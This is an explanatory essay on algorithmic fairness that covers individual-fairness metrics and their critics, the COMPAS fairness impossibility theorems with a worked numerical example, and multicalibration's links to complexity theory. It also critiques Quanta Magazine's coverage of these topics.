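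Critics have also pointed out that a lender with an unbiased measure of similarity would already have most of what it needs to make unbiased decisions. The paper partly anticipates this by noting that a measure doesn't dictate a decision. Two advertisers can use the same one even though one may want people with good credit and the other people with poor credit. But someone still has to do the hard part of measuring creditworthiness without bias.

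Much of the later research asks people for judgements that are easier to make than assigning a numerical distance. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask whether person i is more like person j or person k. They assume the true distance is a weighted combination of differences in people's attributes, and that the answers are noisy. Their algorithm roughly estimates the weights, then improves the estimate step by step. They prove it converges quickly to the true metric, and in their experiments a classifier that was fair under the estimated metric was about as fair under the true one. Their method could greatly reduce the work of building a metric, but it assumes that a true metric exists, which Dwork doubts.

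*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism* (2025) describes an experiment to decide whether race belongs in the metric for programs that predict reoffending. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a proposed metric rates as very similar but whose risk scores are very different. If the metric is good, they should find the difference unfair, so each answer of "fair" counts against it. If a metric that includes race does significantly worse than one that doesn't, the designers would leave race out. The metric therefore depends on the crowdworkers' sense of fairness, including their prejudices. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, warns that metrics learned from people may encode their implicit bias. He also argues that for many tasks no metric is possible, because the values involved have no common scale.

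Researchers can also do without a complete metric. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) observes that people often can't define fairness but can recognise an unfair case, so it asks them to judge particular pairs of individuals. Other researchers apply the condition only to people who are similar enough, an approach that *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) reviews. This requires a similarity threshold, and *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) argues that researchers often leave it vague, which makes their results inconsistent. Dwork later worked on multicalibration, which requires accurate predictions in many groups at once and needs no similarity metric.

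### The case against formal definitions

Some critics think a better metric would not help much. In a post that Brubaker recommended to Quanta's newsletter readers as "provocative", Ben Recht rejects the mathematical approach to fairness altogether. Hu and Green (2018) had already criticised Dwork's paper, among others, for replacing a moral ideal with a technical condition and assuming that meeting the condition achieves the ideal.

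Arvind Narayanan, whom Quanta interviewed in 2023, has come to a similar view. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), he argues that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal little about what happens to people, because so much depends on the institution that uses it. He asks readers to imagine that journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and argues that it would still be questionable to lock people up for crimes they have not committed. Individual fairness does not address this objection because it only compares people with one another, so a court that jailed everyone with the same probability would satisfy it.

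Narayanan's criticism of hiring software is less damaging to individual fairness. He complains that vendors advertise audits for bias but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether their products can predict job performance. Journalists found that one tool gave the same video interview a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An audit of acceptance rates by race or sex could easily miss that. It would violate Dwork's condition, though, since any sensible metric would put the two versions of the interview at distance zero.

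He also objects that definitions make political choices look technical. In 2016 Amazon chose which neighbourhoods got free same-day delivery, and said it based the choice on cost and efficiency. The share of Black residents the service reached was less than half the share of white residents. He thinks democratic politics should settle how much of the country's history Amazon should have to make up for. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and instead find out what they value by choosing between particular policies. If Lindblom was right, a regulator can't simply write down a good metric in advance, but asking people about particular pairs of applicants is much closer to how Lindblom thought officials reason.

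Ben Green of the University of Michigan came to his doubts through practical work, which he describes in an interview about his 2026 book, *Algorithmic Realism*. According to *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), Green's team built a system to show the city of Memphis which properties needed investment. The city couldn't maintain the system, which stopped working soon after the handover, and didn't have the money to act on its predictions anyway. Green later studied algorithms that met the usual standards of accuracy and fairness but failed because the people meant to use them misunderstood the results or didn't want them. He would judge an algorithm by its effects in the world.

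*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) reaches a related conclusion through mathematics. It shows that common formal definitions of fairness typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that a different policy would do better on every goal. A college that followed such a definition could end up with a class both less diverse and less well prepared than it might have had. This is a serious objection to using a definition as a fixed rule.

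Dwork concedes to Hartnett that treating similar people similarly is "clearly not the entire story". The paper calls its approach "decidedly 'local'" and warns that fair decisions in each separate area may not add up to a just society. Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among many but doesn't think it can define fairness. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Jane Bambauer and Zarsky, the scholar who supplied the interview example, defend compromise and complain that policy documents condemn algorithms for one kind of unfairness without assessing whether another design would do better overall.

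The two sides are closer on the purpose of a fairness definition. In their textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors, including Moritz Hardt, treat fairness measures as diagnostics that can reveal a problem, never as constraints to satisfy. Dwork and her colleagues proposed a constraint, but they also noted that an auditor could use it to detect unfairness in an existing classifier, even with data the classifier never had. Although Narayanan wants politics to settle the goals, he accepts that an institution that automates its decisions has to state those goals explicitly and make them public. Dwork asked for roughly the same thing with the metric.

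## Conflicting fairness criteria and the 2024 article on multicalibration

Arvind Narayanan's thought experiment, in which journalists find no racial disparity in COMPAS, reverses what happened. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the program's scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not rearrested, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

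Both claims were true. As Raghavan (2024) recounts in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, the two sides disagreed much more about which figures measure bias than about the figures themselves. By the end of 2016, researchers had proved an *impossibility result* showing that certain fairness criteria cannot all hold together except in special cases, so no realistic program could have satisfied both sides.

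### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, groups C and D each contain 1,000 defendants. In group C, 500 would reoffend, and in group D, 200 would, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. A program flags some defendants as high risk. In each group, it flags 80% of the people who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags would reoffend.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
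| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, would reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group C as in group D. This is because group C has more flags, and therefore more mistaken ones, and fewer people who would not reoffend.

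Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule. If p is the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate).

For group C this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for group D it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the difference comes from p/(1 − p), which is four times as large in group C.

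Adjusting the program would create other problems. It could flag another 120 people in group D who would not reoffend. That would raise the group's false positive rate to 20%, but only half of the group's flags would then be correct. Or the program could remove three quarters of the flags in group C at random. That group's false positive rate would fall to 5% and 80% of its remaining flags would still be correct, but the program would miss 80% of the people in group C who would reoffend.

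The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the program makes no mistakes. Chouldechova's formula also allows an exception when every flag is right, because both groups then have a false positive rate of zero, even if the program misses half the reoffenders in each.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Equal PPVs and equal false negative rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova also calculates how such gaps affect punishment. If a flag added 12 months to a sentence in the example above, people who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group C and 0.6 in group D.

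### The version for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They ask for three things:

- *Calibration* within each group: among people given a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to have the outcome.
- The people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups.
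- The people who do not have the outcome should also get the same average score in both groups.

Their proof, applied to the example, uses y for the average score of people who would reoffend and x for the average score of people who would not. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would reoffend. For group C, 500x + 500y = 500, so x = 1 − y. For group D, 800x + 200y = 200, so 4x = 1 − y. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and a program could satisfy them by giving everyone the same score.

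The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to judges as much as to algorithms. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between fairness criteria to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions were incompatible.

### How Quanta presents the conflict

Hartnett's interview with Dwork appeared in Quanta Magazine two months after Kleinberg and colleagues posted their theorem and a month after the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), but it mentions neither. Hartnett's words "Maybe even impossible" refer to finding a similarity metric. The omission is understandable, since the theorems were new and the interview was about individual fairness rather than group error rates.

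Han's remark about fairness definitions, in the introduction to Quanta Magazine's 2023 interview with Narayanan, comes closest to describing the conflict between fairness criteria. The wording is slightly garbled, because it describes a definition as satisfying metrics when only a classifier can do that, and it doesn't indicate that the conflict depends on base rates. In the interview itself, Narayanan makes a different point, that no single statistical criterion can express everything people want from fairness, which would be true even if all the criteria were compatible.

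Brubaker writes in the 2025 newsletter that there are many ways to divide a population into groups, and that one algorithm can't always look fair "from every vantage point". The second claim is right, but the first suggests the wrong reason for it, because the criteria in the example conflict even though there is only one way to divide the population. Having many groups is a separate difficulty, and the one that multicalibration does most to solve.

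Klarreich's explainer on cake-cutting deals with a different kind of conflict. In an invented example, half a cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Ann wants only chocolate, while Bob likes both equally. If Ann gets the chocolate and Bob the vanilla, neither prefers the other's share, but Ann has everything she wants and Bob has half. If Bob also gets a third of the chocolate, each has two thirds of what they want, but their combined satisfaction is lower. This conflict comes from people's tastes and involves no predictions, so a reader could understand it and still not see why COMPAS's critics and defenders were both right.

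Other outlets have told general readers about the theorems. An op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, *Why an algorithm can never truly be 'fair'* (2022), introduces them through cancer diagnosis and concludes that "All algorithms are unfair according to some definition of fairness." The 2016 theorems have exceptions, so this conclusion is slightly too strong, but the op-ed would have prepared readers for Quanta's next article on fairness better than anything in Quanta did.

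### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Chandrasekaran's 2024 article in Quanta Magazine uses a weather forecast to introduce two fairness tools. Suppose it rains on 40% of days. A program that predicts a 40% chance of rain every day has the right average, and so does one that predicts certain rain on 40% of days, even if they are the wrong days. Chandrasekaran calls this *multiaccuracy* and writes that such a program may fail if someone asks about Tuesday. The article explains that *multicalibration* makes predictions accurate for "all days, or just Tuesday".

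This misplaces the difference between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Multiaccuracy already requires the average forecast to be right in every group in a chosen collection, so if Tuesdays are one of the groups, the average for Tuesdays must be right. Multicalibration also requires each forecast value to be right within each group. Suppose it rains on 40 of 100 Tuesdays, and a program predicts an 80% chance of rain on 50 of them and no chance on the rest. Its average forecast is 40%, as multiaccuracy requires. But if it rained on 20 of the "80%" Tuesdays and 20 of the others, the forecasts were no help in predicting which Tuesdays would be rainy. Multicalibration would require rain on about 40 of the 50 Tuesdays with an 80% forecast.

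The formal definitions are in Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, the paper that the article reports. Let g(x) be person x's true probability of having the outcome and h(x) the prediction, and let f(x) be 1 if x belongs to a particular group and 0 otherwise. The predictor is multiaccurate if, for every group in the collection,

|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ α,

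where E is the average over everyone and α is a small tolerance. It is multicalibrated if the same holds among the people who receive each score v:

|E[f(x)(g(x) − v) | h(x) = v]| ≤ α.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration and proved that it is achievable for any collection of large groups, including overlapping ones such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. The resulting predictor is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. The basic method is to find a group and a score where the predictions are too high or too low on average, correct them, and repeat. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the process has to end. Finding the next group to correct can be slow when the collection is very large.

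### From fair predictions to hard problems

Chandrasekaran's article is mainly about what these definitions contribute to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Casacuberta and colleagues replace people with the inputs to a problem, and groups with simple tests that someone could run on an input.

In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved the *regularity lemma*. They showed that any function g, however complicated, has a simple substitute h, built from roughly 1/α² of the tests, that none of the tests can distinguish from g by more than α. This bound is the same as the condition for multiaccuracy. Vadhan told Quanta the connection was "just a change in terminology".

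Multicalibration is stronger, so the researchers asked whether it would give stronger theorems. Their main example is *Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma*. Suppose every efficient method of answering a yes-or-no question gets at least 10% of inputs wrong. Different methods could err on different inputs, but by the lemma there is one fixed set of inputs, the *hard core*, on which no efficient method does much better than a coin toss. In the best version of the lemma, the hard core contains at least 20% of all inputs, since guessing on 20% of them produces errors on 10%.

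Quanta's illustration gives the wrong size for the hard core. It describes a region with a wet season and a dry season, where forecasters are right 90% of the time and the hard core is the remaining 10% of days, when rain and clear skies are equally likely. A forecaster who guessed on those days would be right on half of them, for an overall accuracy of 95%. For 90% accuracy, the hard core should be about 20% of days.

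The new theorem drops the assumption that the problem is hard. It shows that the inputs of any yes-or-no function can be divided into a small number of pieces, each corresponding to a group of people with the same score. Within a large enough piece, no test can distinguish the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs. If 30% of the answers in a piece are "yes", those inputs and an equal number of randomly chosen "no" inputs form a hard core that covers 60% of the piece. A piece where every answer is "no" has no hard core.

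The original lemma follows from this. If every efficient method errs on at least 10% of inputs, the less common answer must account for at least 10% of inputs on average across the pieces. Otherwise an efficient method could identify each input's piece, give that piece's more common answer, and err on fewer than 10% of inputs. The pieces' hard cores therefore cover at least 20% of the inputs in total.

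Earlier researchers had divided the inputs in a similar way, but their methods could require exponentially many pieces. The article reports this well but doesn't explain that the newer method avoids the problem by merging pieces as well as splitting them. It somewhat overstates the result when it says that fairness tools can "isolate the precise regions" that make a problem hard. A fairly simple procedure can sort inputs into pieces, but the theorem only proves that a hard core exists in each piece and gives no efficient way to recognise its members.

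The same approach strengthened two other theorems that the article doesn't mention. One of them, the dense model theorem, was a crucial part of Ben Green and Terence Tao's proof that the prime numbers contain arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences. The article also says that an earlier paper had shown both fairness tools to be equivalent to existing theorems about graphs. This is right for multiaccuracy, but in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023) needed a new notion for multicalibration, which they named "intermediate regularity".

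### Fairness "across the board"

The example of groups C and D contradicts the article's statement, made before it turns to complexity, that "Multicalibration should guarantee fairness across the board." Suppose the program gives everyone it flags a score of 80%. Of the people it doesn't flag, 100 of 500 in group C and 40 of 800 in group D would reoffend, so it gives them scores of 20% and 5%. Every score is now right in each group and in the population as a whole, which makes the program multicalibrated for that collection, but the false positive rates are still 20% for group C and 5% for group D.

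A more sophisticated program could narrow the gap at one cut-off. But multicalibration includes calibration within each group, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies. Unless the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, their average scores must differ among people who would reoffend, among people who would not, or both. In the COMPAS dispute, multicalibration would have strengthened Northpointe's defence without answering ProPublica's complaint.

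The guarantee also covers only the groups in the collection, and it depends on how well the recorded outcomes reflect people's actual behaviour. COMPAS's developers and critics both used new arrests to measure reoffending. If the police arrest people in one neighbourhood more readily than in another for the same behaviour, a multicalibrated program will accurately reproduce that difference. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were more careful than Quanta, claiming strong guarantees against "forms of discrimination", which allows that other forms may remain.

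### Responses to the theorems

Some researchers conclude that one criterion should be given up. The designers of risk assessments have mostly kept calibration. Raghavan describes an argument by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel that error rates are a poor guide to fairness because they depend on people whom the decision barely concerns. If the police brought in another 1,000 people from group C, none of whom would reoffend or be flagged, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20% to under 7%, even though the program treated nobody differently. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues against relying on calibration because it concerns what we should believe about people, while fairness concerns what we do to them. She prefers to compare the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives. In the example, that ratio is one to one in both groups, so the program would pass.

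Other researchers ask only that the criteria hold approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that this is possible only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect, but "approximately" can allow sizable differences. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let PPV and both error rates differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many combinations that qualified as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. The gap in the Broward County data was 12 points. Suppose flags there were right 70% of the time for Black defendants and 65% for white ones, with false negative rates of 45% and 40%. The false positive rates would then be about 25% and 21%, so all three gaps would be within the limit. This example doesn't show that any program could achieve those rates. Bell and colleagues also tested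 real datasets and often found a qualifying selection of people, but they searched for it using the true outcomes, which a real program never has.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) relates the total unfairness of a set of scores to their accuracy. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population, the total is the sum of the miscalibration within groups and the gaps between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome, each weighted by how many people it affects and how mixed the groups are. This total always equals the mean squared error of the scores multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are represented among people with and without the outcome. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.115. Group C makes up 71% of the people who would reoffend and 38% of those who would not, a difference of 0.33, so the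 total is about 0.038. Because the scores are calibrated in each group, all of it comes from gaps in average scores. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only replace one form of unfairness with another, while better predictions reduce the total. A small total doesn't prove that the scores are fair, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

Smola and Smola are more pessimistic. They prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a program can satisfy any finite list of criteria of the usual kind and still violate another one. Each criterion compares one average between the groups, and no finite list of averages can capture every possible difference. But the violated criterion may be a complicated combination of characteristics that nobody would consider relevant to fairness. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a certificate based on a checklist, but a weaker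 reason to think a program that passes a well-chosen checklist is unfair. They also show that adding well-chosen criteria steadily reduces the largest difference that could remain.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to incentives, an institution can first add randomness to its decisions to equalise the error rates, then adjust the penalties or rewards until both groups behave alike. This makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict, but the same decision may then carry different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty note that fines scaled to income already work this way. In a criminal court, the approach could mean a longer sentence for one race than for another with the same risk label, which would be harder to defend than the original gap in error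 rates. It also wouldn't help where the outcome isn't a choice, as with most diseases.

Raghavan's survey ends with proposals to change how the predictions are used. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson would treat a high score as a sign that someone needs support. The arithmetic would stay the same, but if a flag brought help with housing or drug treatment instead of a longer stay in jail, the 100 people wrongly flagged in group C would have much less reason to complain, while the 100 people the program missed would have more, because they would go without that help.
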